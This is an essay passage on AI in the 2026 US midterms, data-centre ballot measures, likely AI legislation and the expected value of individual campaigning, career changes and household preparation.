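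The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Fortune (2026) found that, after 35 elections, AI companies were getting very little for their money.

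In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage says it picked. In South Carolina, it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Two groups that want to make AI money a political liability opposed a total of ten candidates, all of whom lost.

Party seems to have mattered much more than who paid for the advertisements, so these results don't show that voters rewarded support for AI safety. Most of the ten losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First's record is more informative because it supported candidates from both parties. Gage reports that the Democrats it supported won and most of the Republicans lost. In one Florida district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by the industry network, beat the Republican whom Public First had supported.

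The success rates that campaign groups report can also mislead. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examines a cryptocurrency network that boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

### Local votes on data centres

Voters had a much more direct effect in local ballots. They sided against data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, 21 of them in Ohio (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

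In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to stop new data centres until the state had passed laws on their water and electricity use. Democrats who opposed rapid building also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned American capacity.

Not all opposition to data centers is preparation for AGI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes voters who were worried about energy bills, land use and local control. A company that can't build in Piqua may build in another state or country, and a local ban doesn't make its models safer. But if enough places refuse, companies will have less computing power and AI may progress more slowly, which would give governments more time.

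### Whether AI decided votes, and what may become law

Polls differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% rated the two together as at least a major influence on how they voted for Congress. The questions differ, since a voter can have several major influences but only one most important issue. People are also more likely to call an issue important when an interviewer suggests it, as in Gallup's 1999 polls.

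Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes Democratic victories partly to voters' anger over data centres. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests, and the evidence mostly supports him. But he argues that the election made strong AI law much more likely, because the winners say AI is a priority and members of Congress have less reason to fear the industry's money. He and his colleagues compare AI with gun safety and abortion, which were rarely most voters' top issues but still influenced enough voters to swing elections.

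Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in the first few months of 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. It would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 56 seats the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Trump would also have to sign the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and, if they end up with 261 House seats, 29 Republican representatives.

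By early December, Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor anything stronger. The new members don't take their seats until 3 January 2027, when all unfinished bills expire. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver. Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to split over what to pass, because many different kinds of Democrat won.

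Investigations will probably come sooner than laws. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a running list of those that members of Congress have announced. Investigators can force companies to disclose what they know, but the threat of investigation may also discourage voluntary promises. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises clients to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments". If companies follow that advice, the public will depend even more on Congress to pass binding rules.

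### What one person's effort achieves

Nobody seems to have measured how much one person's campaigning changes AI policy, but good experiments exist on other subjects. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole chose at random which Michigan legislators would get phone calls from constituents about a bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

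That was the effect of a whole campaign, not of a single call. Suppose 50 people called each legislator, and each legislator's vote had a one-in-200 chance of deciding the bill. Each call then raised the bill's chance of passing by 0.12 ÷ 50 ÷ 200, or about one in 80,000. Members of Congress hear from far more people and face stronger pressure from their parties. If a call to one of them has a hundredth of the effect, it raises a bill's chance of passing by about one in eight million.

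Volunteers are better at getting supporters to vote than at changing minds. Trials of door-to-door visits suggest that about 15 conversations produce one extra voter. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 experiments on persuasion in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect was zero. A volunteer who wants AI laws will therefore usually do more by visiting people who already agree but may not vote.

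Donating to campaigns can help people get access to senior officials. In another experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local members who had donated to campaigns. The group told some offices, chosen at random, about the donations, and senior officials from those offices were three to four times as likely to attend. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

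A small donation adds little to a race like the one in New York, where Bores lost despite $15 million in support. It may do more at an organisation short of money. Todd told Qureshi that METR had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter, so finishing them all would take four to seven years. Donations would speed this up only if METR could find good people to hire, so a donor should ask about hiring first.

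### Small chances of helping many people

A single vote rarely decides the result. Suppose 6,000 other people vote on a local data centre, and every result between 40% and 60% in favour is equally likely. That range contains about 1,200 possible totals, so one more vote has about a one in 1,200 chance of breaking a tie. For the 2008 US presidential election, Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that a vote's chance of deciding the result was one in 60 million on average and one in 10 million in the most favourable states.

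In a larger electorate, each vote is less likely to be decisive, but the result affects more people. If the electorate and the number of people affected both grow a thousandfold, the expected public benefit of a vote stays about the same, while the voter's own expected benefit falls to a thousandth. Voting in a national election can therefore make sense for someone who cares about other people, even though the voter can expect almost no personal benefit.

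The same reasoning applies to campaigning. Let $p$ be the amount by which a person's effort raises the chance of a good law, $b$ the law's benefit to each person, $N$ the number of other people it helps, and $c$ the cost of the effort. Let $w$ be how much the person values a benefit to a stranger compared with the same benefit to themselves. The effort is worthwhile if

$$p\,b\,(1+wN) > c$$

Suppose a law would cut every American's risk of dying in an AI disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Regulators value a statistical life at $13 million, so the law would be worth $13,000 to each of 340 million people. Suppose also that someone campaigns for the law for ten hours, time they value at $200, and raises its chance of passing by one in ten million. At that rate, 100,000 such people would together raise the chance by one percentage point, which would be a good result.

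The campaigner's own expected benefit is about a tenth of a cent, while the total expected benefit to everyone is $442,000. The ten hours are therefore worthwhile for anyone who values a stranger's benefit at more than about 1/2,200 of their own. Someone who gives strangers no weight would have to raise the law's chance of passing by 1.5 percentage points alone, which hardly anyone can do, so they would do better to spend the $200 on bottled water and a backup way to pay.

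The altruist's case depends on supporting the right law. If there is a 55% chance that the law does this much good and a 45% chance that it does equal harm, the expected benefit falls by nine-tenths, to $44,000. If the altruist can't tell which is more likely, the expected benefit falls to zero, and the ten hours would be better spent learning more or helping in some other way.

### Changing career

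A full-time job gives a person far more chances to influence institutions than an occasional call does. Todd's organisation, 80,000 Hours, argues that many more people should work on reducing the risks of AI. Todd told Qureshi in May 2026 that forecasters with good records gave about a 10% chance of AI beginning to automate AI research that year. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. If that happened, each leading company might have the equivalent of ten million researchers and make five years' progress in one.

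Todd thinks people with no technical background can help. Organisations he considers effective told 80,000 Hours that they were short of managers, accountants and recruiters, and they also need people who can write or work in government. He suggests reading for a few weeks, asking people at those organisations what they need, and producing some work to show them. He thinks some people could change jobs within a few months.

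He considers three scenarios: AGI by 2029, a slower arrival, and a plateau lasting decades. Not everyone has to plan for the earliest date. A senior official can influence policy now, while a new graduate may have much more influence after some years of training.

Suppose a graduate can do one unit of useful work a year now, or train for three years and then do three units a year, and only work done before AGI counts. If AGI comes in three years, starting now produces three units and training produces none. If it comes in ten years, starting now produces ten units and training produces 21. The graduate should train unless they think the three-year case is at least 79% likely. An official whose work would improve by only a fifth after the same training should start now in either case.

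Few posts are open, however. Stephen McAleese counted only about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety in 2025. The field is short of experienced managers, but it doesn't have a job for everyone who wants one. If the runner-up would have done a job 90% as well, the person hired adds only a tenth of the value of their work. Someone with a rare skill adds much more, and so does someone who starts a useful organisation that would not otherwise exist.

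The cost to the applicant can also be high. A person earning $80,000 a year who leaves work for three months to prepare gives up $20,000 and may not find a new job. Preparing in the evenings costs much less and lets them keep their current job while they look. Todd says he feels less stressed when he is doing his part, but that is a poor reason to take a large pay cut.

A job meant to reduce risk could also increase it. Safety work at an AI company may make its products easier to sell and help it raise money for more powerful models. People who agree about the danger disagree about what to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that faster progress in AI methods now might make a later intelligence explosion less sudden. Hashim and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who wants companies to stop AI progress now, even if only one or two go first. They can't both be right,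 so some people who change career to reduce risk will probably make things worse.

Doubts about short timelines do less damage to the case for changing career, as long as the person learns skills they can use elsewhere. An accountant at a safety organisation can still work as an accountant if AGI takes 30 years, but someone who abandons a medical degree because they expect AGI by 2029 has much more to lose. 80,000 Hours exists to encourage such career changes, and Todd was promoting a book about them when he spoke to Qureshi, so readers would benefit from advice from people outside the field as well.

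### The case for looking after one's own household

Some people conclude that institutions are too slow and households must look after themselves. Much supports this view. Even on Hashim's hopeful schedule, Congress would not pass its first strong AI law until 2027, and an agency would then need time to write rules and hire staff. Mukunda thought American families had shown more foresight than their government in November. A family can buy three days of food and water today, without waiting for legislation.

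Because institutions are slow, people need to start pressing them early. Bilge thinks nobody is prepared for superintelligence but, unlike the preppers, responds by asking readers to contact their lawmakers. A household that gives up on institutions still depends on them for everything in MacAskill and Moorhouse's table. It also has time to both prepare and campaign, since the emergency steps for a British family took six or seven hours and a letter to a politician takes one hour.

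Politicians can also move quickly when they fear losing their jobs. Abbott had presided over a boom in data centres for years, but on 21 September, six weeks before the election, he told the Texas environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for them. He still lost the election.
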